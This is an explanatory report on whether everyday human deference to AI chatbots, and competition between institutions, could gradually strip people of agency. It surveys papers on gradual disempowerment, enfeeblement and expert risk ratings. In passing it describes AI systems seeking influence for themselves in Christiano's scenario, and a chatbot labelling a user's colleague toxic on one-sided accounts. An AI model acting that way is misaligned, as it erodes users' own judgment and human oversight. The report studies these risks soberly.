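# From small acts of deference to AI to a loss of human agency: arguments, evidence and measurements

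## What deferring to an AI means, and what losing human agency would mean

Deferring to an AI means adopting its answer or choice in place of one's own judgment, whether or not one notices. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it) now answer almost any question at almost no cost, and people ask them about anything from the wording of an email to whether to leave a job. Most of these episodes are minor. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and policy researchers disagree about whether they can add up to a loss of human agency. Agency here means people's capacity, individually or together, to set aims and have their choices shape outcomes.

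### One rejected candidate

Suppose a manager is choosing between two finalists for a job. If she pastes both applications into a chatbot, asks which candidate to reject, compares the answer with her own interview notes and then decides, she has taken advice. If she has already chosen and only has the chatbot write and send the rejection letter, she has delegated a task. If she rejects whichever candidate the chatbot names, because it named them, she has deferred. If after two years of deferring she can no longer tell a strong application from a weak one without help, she has lost a skill.

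A transcript of the manager's chat might look the same whether she took advice or deferred. The difference is what happens to her own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) also distinguishes between an AI's output replacing a person's reasons for believing something and joining them as one more reason to weigh. Lange, a philosopher, calls both "deference" and recommends a version of the weighing kind, but here the word means only replacement. Replacement isn't always foolish, but Lange would have people hold back when, for instance, the question lies outside the system's tested domain or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The manager has some of that evidence, since she met the candidates and the chatbot did not.

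Writers in this field use terms inconsistently. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" for something very close to deference as defined here: taking an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Including framing is useful because our manager could pick the candidate herself and still have deferred to the chatbot on what the job needs. This would be the case if the chatbot's reply compared the two candidates on "leadership potential" and she never asked whether the job called for any. In writing on AI safety, "defer" can have a much broader meaning. The essay *How do we more safely defer to AIs* uses it for a future in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

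In this report, delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI to carry out. It may or may not involve deferring to the AI on what matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than splitting up a job, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. The paper sorts tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can verify the outcome, whether success is a matter of fact or of preference, and whether anyone can undo the effects. For example, a manager who changes her mind about a rejection letter can discard it only if the AI hasn't sent it yet.

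How much work an AI does is a poor guide to who makes the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes the amount of work an AI carries out from who keeps authority over consequential decisions. The manager could have the chatbot sort and summarise the applications, schedule the interviews and draft every letter, and still choose the candidate herself. She could also do all that work by hand, then ask the chatbot which candidate to choose and follow its answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) divides AI help into consultation, drafting and acting on someone's behalf. Deference can happen in any of the three, even consultation, where the human formally does everything.

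Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. It can happen without deference. A manager who always chooses for herself but never writes her own letters may forget how to write a kind one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a lost skill as disempowering only when the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what one values, or acting on those values. It gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS as a loss that doesn't count. Judging job candidates probably comes closer to meeting the paper's criterion than celestial navigation does, because a manager who can't judge candidates also can't tell when the chatbot has misjudged one.

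### One person's agency and a group's

Individual agency is a person's capacity to set aims and have their choices shape what happens. Several published definitions are similar. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world and divides it into five dimensions: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating or changing large systems and institutions. A person can gain agency in one dimension while losing it in another.

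Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency down differently, into capacities that humans, animals and machines have in varying degrees. These are representing one's situation, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened, and doing all this more or less independently. Deferring to an AI can reduce how much a person learns from mistaken expectations. A manager who predicts that a quiet candidate will do well, hires them and turns out to be wrong has learned something about quiet candidates. If she adopts a chatbot's prediction without forming her own, she has much less of an expectation to correct and so learns less.

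Collective agency is the same capacity in a group, such as a team, a town or an electorate. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can also have agency in its own right. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model collective agency with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In politics, collective agency includes being able to hold the powerful to account, which is part of IE University's definition of political agency.

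A group can lose agency even as its members gain it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a resident who asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest for development. To extend their example, suppose two thousand residents of the town do this. Many of them have never written to the council before, and now each can send a clear letter arguing for what they want, so their individual agency has meaningfully increased. But suppose nearly all of them use the same assistant, which treats the matter as a choice between jobs and trees. None of the letters mention the disused rail yard across town, where the developer could have built without felling anything. The council now hears from many more people, but they raise far fewer possibilities, and the town has become worse at finding out what it would choose. Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of influence agenda control, meaning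 power over a decision that comes from choosing which options the deciders see.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a less dramatic case, in which a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This helps the manager but makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate its own work. Boudreaux, who researches how groups of humans could lose their agency, says in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to manage.

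### Why a count of conversations is not a measure of power

Researchers can't work out how much power has moved by counting the conversations in chat logs in which people defer to AI. Deference is hard to recognise in a transcript, but there are other reasons too.

The manager may have deferred to the AI without losing any agency. She may have been about to reject the same candidate anyway, the decision may have been trivial, or her director might have overruled her whatever she did. Deference can also be appropriate, as when children defer to their parents. Sharma and colleagues therefore look for situational disempowerment rather than treating deference as a harm in itself. A person is situationally disempowered when they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

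A more technical reason comes from trying to define power formally. Yang and colleagues measure a person's influence as the mutual information between what the person does over the next few steps and the state of the world afterwards, which is how much an observer would learn about the outcome from knowing the person's actions. If the manager is equally likely to pick either finalist and her entry on the form settles who gets the job, her influence over the hire is one bit. If the personnel system hires the top-ranked applicant whatever she enters, her influence is zero, even if she has never deferred to anything.

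If she copies the chatbot's answer into the form every time, her entry still decides who is hired, and the measure stays at one bit as long as the chatbot names each finalist about half the time. But she no longer makes the judgment herself. She has lost what *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, calls "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. A claim about power therefore has to cover both whether people's acts make a difference and whether those acts are their own. A count of deferential chats is, at best, evidence about the second.

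### From one conversation to a society

Small acts of deference to AI would change who decides in a society only if five conditions held. People would have to defer often, and on things that matter. The AI would have to actually make the choice in those cases. People would have to become less able to choose on their own. The effects would have to accumulate across people instead of cancelling out, and institutions would have to adapt in ways that are hard to reverse.

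The condition about frequency is complicated, because how often someone defers to an AI doesn't determine how much each decision matters. Accepting fifty suggested synonyms a day gives away very little agency, far less than asking once whether to leave a marriage and doing what the reply recommends.

Long before chatbots, economists analysed whether the choice really passes from a boss to a subordinate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks her favourite. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because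 she might pick something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, even though the boss could overrule every proposal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subordinate is a chatbot. If the manager studies the applications properly for one post in five, and the chatbot has an informed recommendation nine times out of ten, its recommendations determine 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of her hires, though she signs off on all of them. She may also be much better off. If the chatbot's picks are worth on average 90% of what her best choice would be worth, she gets about 85% of the best possible value (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 20% if she could fill only the posts she had studied herself, leaving aside the effort of studying them. The same arrangement reduces her control and improves her results, which is a large part of why people disagree about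 whether to object to it.

The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests, such as an easier job or a better career, and the boss's loss of control is harmful when those interests diverge from the boss's. The model can still apply to a chatbot that wants nothing, since a steady lean, meaning a side it favours on questions with more than one defensible answer, would have much the same effect. In their account, conditions such as overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, and a manager with forty applications to review on a Friday afternoon would probably face both. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs while managers keep the formal sign-off.

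If the manager then gets worse at judging candidates herself, E falls further, because she learns less from the same hour with the applications. Her loss of skill would therefore further reduce her control.

The effects described so far stay within one office. If one firm's chatbot favours polished prose and another's favours long experience, a candidate whom the first firm rejects may do well at the second, and across the labour market these biases partly cancel out. But if every firm uses the same system, they all reject the same candidate. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, the outcome depends on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far they adapt to each user, how varied the questions are, how many people take the advice, and how closely their actions follow it. Both researchers regard convergence as a risk that has to be measured, not as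 a given.

Habits of deferring to AI become structural when they are hard to reverse. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, calls this state sociotechnical lock-in and draws on two older ideas to explain it. Thomas Schelling observed that people often join in once enough others have, so a few early movers can set off a cascade. Brian Arthur argued that a widely adopted technology can be the better choice even when a rival is superior, because people have learned to use it, others are using it too, and scale has made it cheap. Hiring could go this way. Once firms screen with AI, applicants write with AI and send out ten times as many applications. A manager who would like to read them all herself then no longer has the time or the staff, even though each step made sense to whoever took it.

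All five conditions are less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The conditions surely aren't independent (lost skill, for example, makes it more likely that choices pass to AI), so the true figure could be much higher. Still, finding each condition plausible is not enough to conclude that all five together are plausible.

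The three main views differ over which of these conditions they include or require. The view that many small acts of deference add up to lost control requires all of them. People who think power moves through institutions and competition expect gradual disempowerment, a slow, society-wide loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. They accept that choices pass to AI and that going back becomes difficult, and they expect the effects to accumulate because competition pushes every firm and government the same way. But their view does not require frequent personal deference or deskilling. For example, a manager whose firm removes her from hiring decisions loses her influence over them even if her judgment is as good as before.

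People who think deference is mostly harmless, or that it enlarges agency, can accept that it is common. They tend to deny that the choice passes to the AI, since the human still sets the aims and can refuse, or they compare the lost skills to navigating by the stars, which most people no longer need to do. Some also expect deference to have good collective effects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which also sees serious dangers in AI agents, suggests that agents could act as advocates and mobilise collective power against overreach by companies or governments. Those who hold these views need to refute only one step of the accumulation argument to answer it, but that is not enough to answer the argument from competition, which does not rely on all of those steps.

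## The view that many small acts of deference add up to lost control

People who hold this view expect that many sensible choices to defer to AI, each made to save a little time, will leave humans deciding very little, even if no AI seizes control. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says that each move to delegate a decision might make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them "add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything".

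Boudreaux also thinks people could fail to notice that they were losing control, because decisions would seem to be getting easier and the loss might feel like a relief. Eventually people would still be making choices, but AI would have shaped every option. He lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it produces.

Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about a single life. Someone who acts on a false belief, or on a value that isn't really theirs, changes their own circumstances, and their next choice starts from there. Suppose the hiring manager complains about a colleague to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and it calls him toxic. She stops having lunch with him, he becomes guarded, and she reports his guardedness in her next chat. By the fourth conversation, she is giving a fairly accurate description of a relationship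 that Claude's first answer helped to spoil. Sharma and colleagues found cases of Claude judging people this way based only on a user's account. They compare the process to how people can "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship.

This is an argument and not yet a finding, because the researchers analysed conversations one at a time and couldn't follow anyone over the months that compounding would take. Some of what they saw even points the other way. A few users who sent messages the AI had drafted noticed that the words weren't their own, regretted sending them, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

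### Enfeeblement

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is the writer most associated with the version of this view that focuses on lost skills. He and Mantas Mazeika used the word "enfeeblement" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for a future in which organisations cede control to AI to keep up, and people have little reason to learn anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes the steps. AI systems first take over tasks, then supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any human to manage. This makes the economy more complicated, which gives people a reason to entrust still more critical decisions to the systems. By the time anyone wants to reverse this, livelihoods depend on it and people have lost the skills to take charge again. In this account, people lose control through "small,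 apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money, not through a coup.

The middle step, about complexity, is easy to overlook. A firm can't go back to its old way of working if the work has grown to a volume only AI can handle, as with the manager who has ten times as many applications.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class enfeeblement as an accumulative risk and point out that it can happen without any single AI system behaving badly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical extreme case in which an AI far more intelligent than today's offers people a rest from deciding, and they let it choose what they eat, whom they date, what job they do and how they vote. The step from meals to votes is the weak part of the argument. It rests on a general observation that people give up liberty for convenience, but many people would gladly let an AI choose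 their meals and still refuse to let it choose their vote.

### Christiano's whimper

An early statement of the view, or of a close relative, is Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the fact that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure. It's easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to cut reported crime than to prevent crime. As companies and governments come to run on such systems, society gets better and better at hitting the measurable targets and drifts away from what people wanted the targets to stand for. For a while people notice and patch the measures. Later their reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, and they lose any real influence over where society is going. Christiano calls this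 going out with a whimper. (The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends with a bang.)

Neither Christiano's account nor Boudreaux's has an obvious moment at which things go wrong. But deference plays a much smaller part in Christiano's, where the damage comes from what institutions optimise and nobody has to consult a chatbot. A society whose citizens all made up their own minds could still suffer this damage, though they might notice it sooner.

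### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the argument in numbered steps. A version that most of them could probably accept adds premises 3, 4 and 6 to the five conditions already described:

1. People often defer to AI, including on things that matter. (Empirical.)
2. In many of those cases the AI's answer settles what happens. (Empirical.)
3. Each act of deference is reasonable for the person doing it, given what it saves them. (Partly empirical, partly a value judgment.)
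4. Acts that each make a negligible difference can together make a large one. (Not empirical: a single possible example is enough.)
5. The effects of deferring to AI do accumulate, in people's skills and across the population. (Empirical.)
6. The people making the separate choices don't take the accumulated effect into account, and nobody else does it for them. (Empirical.)
7. Once enough has accumulated, people can't cheaply take the decisions back. (Empirical.)

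Conclusion: if people carry on in this way, they will lose control over decisions that matter to them, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

It's easy to argue for premise 4 and think one has also argued for premise 5. Hardly anyone disputes that small things can add up, but whether these small acts of deference do is an empirical question.

Premise 7 matters because people can lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines *H* as how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 to 1, and *Q* as the probability that, once a hazardous process is under way, people keep their influence or get it back. A manager on a year's parental leave has an *H* of almost zero at work but, with a decent contract, a *Q* of almost one. Much ordinary delegation is similar, because people who hand over decisions usually keep some way to change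 the aims, the rules or the person in charge. Premises 1 to 6 could therefore all be true and still leave a society with low *H* and high *Q*, which would be harmful for years but not catastrophic.

### The railway at Ithaca

Premise 6 is much older than AI. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line didn't earn enough to continue and closed in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had been avoiding it. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, made the case famous in his essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966).

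Suppose 20,000 people would each pay $10 a year to know that the train will be there when it snows, and the line loses $150,000 a year. Together they value the line's existence at $200,000 a year, so keeping it open is worth the money, and everyone would agree to that if asked. But the railway sells only tickets, and in good weather travellers prefer to drive. It closes the line because of low ticket sales, which don't measure what people would pay to keep the train available.

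Human judgment could disappear in the same way the train did. Imagine that the manager's firm employs a team of experienced recruiters. Managers usually ask the chatbot because it is quicker, but they would all like the recruiters to be available for unusual or disputed cases. The finance director sees that hardly anyone calls the team and disbands it.

Kahn's case shows that reasonable small choices can lead to a result that everyone involved would have voted against, but only under three conditions. First, the service has to be all or nothing, so that it can't shrink to fit demand. Second, people have to value it, in total, at more than it costs. If the 20,000 would have paid only $5 each, closing the line was the right decision, and their dismay was only nostalgia. Third, there has to be no convenient way to collect the money. Often there is a way, as when towns subsidise trains or hospitals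 pay doctors to be on call even on nights when no one needs them.

Ithaca's residents also kept their ability to run Ithaca after they lost the train. They could still petition the railway, raise a tax or pay for a better bus. Kahn's argument supports a conclusion about lost control only if the small choices weaken people's ability to make the big one. The recruiters' deference might do this if they were the only people left who could tell the director that the chatbot was choosing badly.

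Somebody tracking the combined effect of many small acts of deference could step in, but the usual measures may be misleading. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, notes that anticipating what people want and sparing them effort can erode their autonomy while raising scores for engagement, compliance and efficiency. The company that makes the robot then sees good results, and users may find out what they've lost only when the company withdraws the robot.

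### Parfit's thousand torturers

The best-known argument for premise 4 comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers the same agony as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

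Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. This moral conclusion is of limited use here, since the torturers know what the buttons do, while the manager copying out a chatbot's answer doesn't know the effect of doing so. But his reasoning about how small effects add up still applies. Every person in a country may be right that their own deferring makes no noticeable difference, and we still wouldn't know what happens when they all defer.

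Parfit's example is set up so that the harms add up, because every button turns the switches the same way and affects the same victims. If half the buttons turned the switches down, the victims would be fine. Parfit also stipulates the total effect, whereas people disagree about the total effect of deferring to AI. And the torturers' buttons do no good, but a thousand people who defer to a chatbot may get a thousand better letters or correct tax returns. Someone who objects to the total has to show that the loss of control is worse than doing without those benefits. That takes a value judgment about how much control is worth, which neither Parfit nor Kahn supplies.

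### Why calculators didn't do it

People have let calculators do an enormous number of sums. Each use was harmless, and the combined effect seems to have been harmless too, even if many adults would now struggle with long division. So premises 1 to 4 can't be enough to show that small acts of deference add up to lost control. The argument also has to identify a relevant difference between AI and calculators.

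Chatbots could differ from calculators by pushing many people's decisions in the same direction. A working calculator gives the answer that a careful person would have reached, so even a billion uses don't favour any particular outcome. Suppose undecided residents would split evenly on whether to build on the forest, but an assistant's lean gives each of them a 51% chance of ending up in favour. Among 100 residents, the expected number in favour is 51, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 5, so the effect is undetectable. Among a million, the expected number is 510,000, and chance typically moves the count by only about 500, so the lean decides the outcome even though it is too slight for anyone to notice in their own case or village. If different assistants lean different ways, much of this effect disappears.

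Another possibility is that people are using up knowledge they share. When the manager stops judging candidates herself, her junior colleagues lose someone they can ask. If many others do the same, a society can run short of people who know enough to catch an AI's mistakes. Arithmetic hasn't reached this shortage, because enough people still understand it to notice if a batch of calculators went wrong. Economists have modeled this kind of shared knowledge.

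Alternatively, the harm may begin only at a threshold, as with the railway. Each avoided journey did the other passengers no harm until 1959, when they lost the line.

Boudreaux relies on a threshold. In the RAND model, it is reached when a group of humans and AIs has enough combined weight to determine a decision. In his worry about options, it is reached when AI has shaped all of them. But that worry also depends on AI systems shaping the options in the same direction. If one assistant never mentions the rail yard and another never mentions the flood risk, the townspeople will hear about both from each other.

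*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its argument mainly on the loss of shared skills, and on growing complexity that makes those skills harder to rebuild. This is probably the easiest version of the argument to test, because researchers can switch the AI off and see how well people manage without it. Christiano's version relies on unrelated institutions drifting in the same direction, because what is easy to measure is much the same everywhere.

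Sharma and colleagues describe a mechanism that can operate within one person, as each distorted choice changes the situation in which that person makes the next one. This may well be how individuals come to harm, but a conclusion about society needs further argument, since different people's choices could be distorted in different directions.

Some people accept that control would pass to AI but question whether that would be bad. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) considers the argument that it is natural to trade capacities for a safer and more predictable life, as single cells did when they joined into organisms and as people do when they give up the freedom to shout "fire" in a crowded theatre. The authors grant much of this, but ask who would have the authority to accept such a bargain for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all agency could ever be completely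 safe. The theatre rule is also a poor precedent, because people made it and can repeal it. And if control passes in small steps, nobody will ever be asked to accept the bargain, which makes it hard to defend as one.

### How experts rate the risk

Surveys of experts show how seriously people who study AI risk take the conclusion, though they can't settle any of the empirical premises. The most detailed ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, panel members give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel rated 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. For each risk they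 felt qualified to judge, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period 2025 to 2030.

Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency, and only two risks had more specialists. Loss of agency was not among the five risks rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. It was also not among the five that the whole panel most often named as a top concern. In the scenario where governments and companies make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and was above 10% for five. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average was between 5% and 10%.

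That number is surprisingly high for such an undramatic process, and it probably shouldn't be taken at face value. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

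The written reasons show that panel members also had different things in mind. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment and the locking-in of values. Another was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. A third named loss of agency as a top concern because the next five years might offer the best chance to prevent it, a view someone could hold while expecting little harm before 2030.

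On the other hand, the scale may understate the loss that Boudreaux describes. It covers ten areas of harm, including civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but agency is not one of them. It would show little harm in a country that kept its elections, rights and wealth while its officials approved whatever an AI proposed. Saeri and colleagues note that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, and five years is a short time for a process that is slow by definition.

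Experts can rank the risk much higher when they write freely. Elon University (2026) collected some 300 pages of essays and comments from experts on human resilience in the age of AI. They worried most about loss of agency, in both everyday and life-altering choices, though asking about resilience makes that answer more likely.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that four acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk, all in the information sector, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. This is weak evidence about how large the risk is, since a company can recognise a problem without publishing it. But it fits Kahn's account, in which the harm from many small decisions goes unrecorded until the railway line closes.

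## The view that power moves through institutions and competition

Ithaca's travellers lost their train because too few of them bought tickets. They could also have lost it while still riding it every day, if the railway company had found freight on the same track more profitable. Passengers had some influence over the timetable only as long as the company needed their fares.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies. They think people could lose most of their influence without any AI seizing power, because institutions would stop needing them.

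### Why institutions have served people

Economies, governments and cultures often serve people badly, but they could serve them much worse. One reason they don't is that people control them deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that these systems can't run without people. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Firms pay people, who spend the money on things they want, so the economy produces those things without anyone planning it.

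Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have a reason to educate the population and avoid provoking a revolt. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, offer some evidence that this dependence matters, because their governments tend to be less answerable to citizens. But Norway has an enormous oil income and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Like Norway, today's democracies would already be democracies when AI reduced their dependence on people.

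Culture also depends on people. A custom or an ideology survives only if people learn it and pass it on, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has put a rough limit on the damage any ideology can do.

### What happens when machines are cheaper

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues reject the comparison between AI and calculators because they expect AI to do the sum and also work out which sum is worth doing, leaving displaced workers with no better job to move up to.

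Competition then makes the change hard to refuse. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower and have higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Young people have less reason to spend years training for work they expect AI to take over, and employers have less reason to train them, so the supply of capable people can shrink before the AI is good enough to replace them. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, workers' spending has less effect on what firms produce.

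A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers loses less by ignoring the workers. If it has also automated its police and army, it has less reason to fear them and no longer depends on soldiers who could refuse orders.

AI systems can now write and recommend cultural material as well as transmit it. Kulveit and colleagues' example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' systems then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a cultural pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily.

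Losses in one area can also cause losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government replaces lost wages with payments funded by AI profits, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may get richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction and say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

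### Objections about ownership, advice and checks

An AI system earns money for whoever owns it. If people own the AI companies, or tax them, they could all stop working and still decide what the economy makes, much as retired shareholders do now. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its developers want, or on power becoming concentrated among a few people. He finds one version somewhat interesting, in which moderately misaligned AI never seeks power, and compares it to Christiano's whimper.

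According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen has made the related objection that somebody will own, and therefore control, each AI. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies that many owners will choose to give up control, because a system that acts alone gets more done than one that keeps stopping to ask. He would add to the paper's argument the explicit premise that anyone who insists on directing their AI loses to someone who doesn't.

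People can also keep their property and lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, Britain's tax inspectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. But English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and beheaded him, and it later replaced another. If owners see their control slipping, they may fight for it as well.

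Even if the ownership objection is right and shareholders keep their influence, that would do little for the hiring manager, who has a salary and a small pension. In Davidson's alternative, a few people end up with the power, and almost everyone else would still lose agency. The objection is therefore a good one against the claim that AI systems will end up in charge, but much weaker against the claim that most people will lose their say.

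Some AI safety researchers also object that aligning individual systems would mostly solve gradual disempowerment, because an assistant that really served its user would warn her that she was losing influence and tell her what to do about it. But even good advice may not free her from competitive pressure. The manager's finance director might ask her AI whether firms that disband their recruiting teams are destroying expertise they will all need later, and the AI might truthfully say yes. If rival firms are cutting costs anyway, its honest advice may still be to disband her own firm's team.

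The critics can respond that AI might also make it much easier for rivals to negotiate and enforce agreements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list better bargaining tools among their remedies. The two sides disagree about whether AI will improve people's ability to coordinate faster than it intensifies competition, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

It is also unclear why the links between institutions should make things worse. The economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well today, so they might correct one another. Voters could tax AI firms, for example, and the money would let people keep supporting the parties and newspapers they like. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can influence one another just as effectively for harmful purposes. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to sway governments and public attitudes. Cheap AI also gives firms, governments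 and individuals a reason to replace people at the same time, so no sector is left outside the process to correct the others.

This is a good reason not to count on the checks, but it doesn't show that they will fail, and the paper doesn't estimate how strong any of these feedbacks is. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar process. In the simulation, institutions' human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These dates follow from assumptions that aren't based on data, so they are weak evidence of what will happen.

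### Where deference fits in

On this view, the manager's habit of deferring to her chatbot is mostly a result of competition, which has left her with more applications than she has time to read. Persuading her to think for herself wouldn't give her more time. If she insisted on reading every application, her firm could give the work to someone faster or stop having a person do it.

Deferring to AI can still speed the process up. A firm will find it easier to remove the manager from hiring if its records show that she agreed with the chatbot 98% of the time. If she has also lost the skill of judging candidates, she can't take over again when the firm regrets its decision. But the same process would continue, probably more slowly, in a society where everyone made up their own minds.

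If people lose influence through accumulated deference to AI, those who never defer should keep most of theirs. But if competition is the cause, they should lose influence too, because fewer outcomes will depend on anyone's judgment.

A researcher could test this by comparing two kinds of workplace. For example, staff at a haulage firm might examine every piece of AI advice critically while rival firms automate fast, and staff at a land registry, which has no rivals, might accept whatever the AI suggests. Kulveit and colleagues' argument predicts that people will lose more influence at the haulage firm, while the accumulation argument predicts a bigger loss at the registry. The researcher would measure how often a different human judgment would have changed the outcome, across all the decisions each organisation makes, including those no human sees. Measuring only the decisions that still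 reach a person would miss most of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

Even the most careful user may already be unable to control some outcomes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes failures that arise when different organisations' AI agents deal with each other and that no single organisation's controls can address. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a task in many steps. A buyer whose agent negotiates with a supplier's agent could read every message her own agent sent and still be unable to fix a fault in how the two interact.

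### Teams of people and AI

Sharma and colleagues propose a link between the two arguments. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They expect that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams are faster or cheaper than people working unaided, they will win business from them. If the people in the teams are also situationally disempowered, so that their work reflects values they don't hold, more and more of the work that matters will drift from human values.

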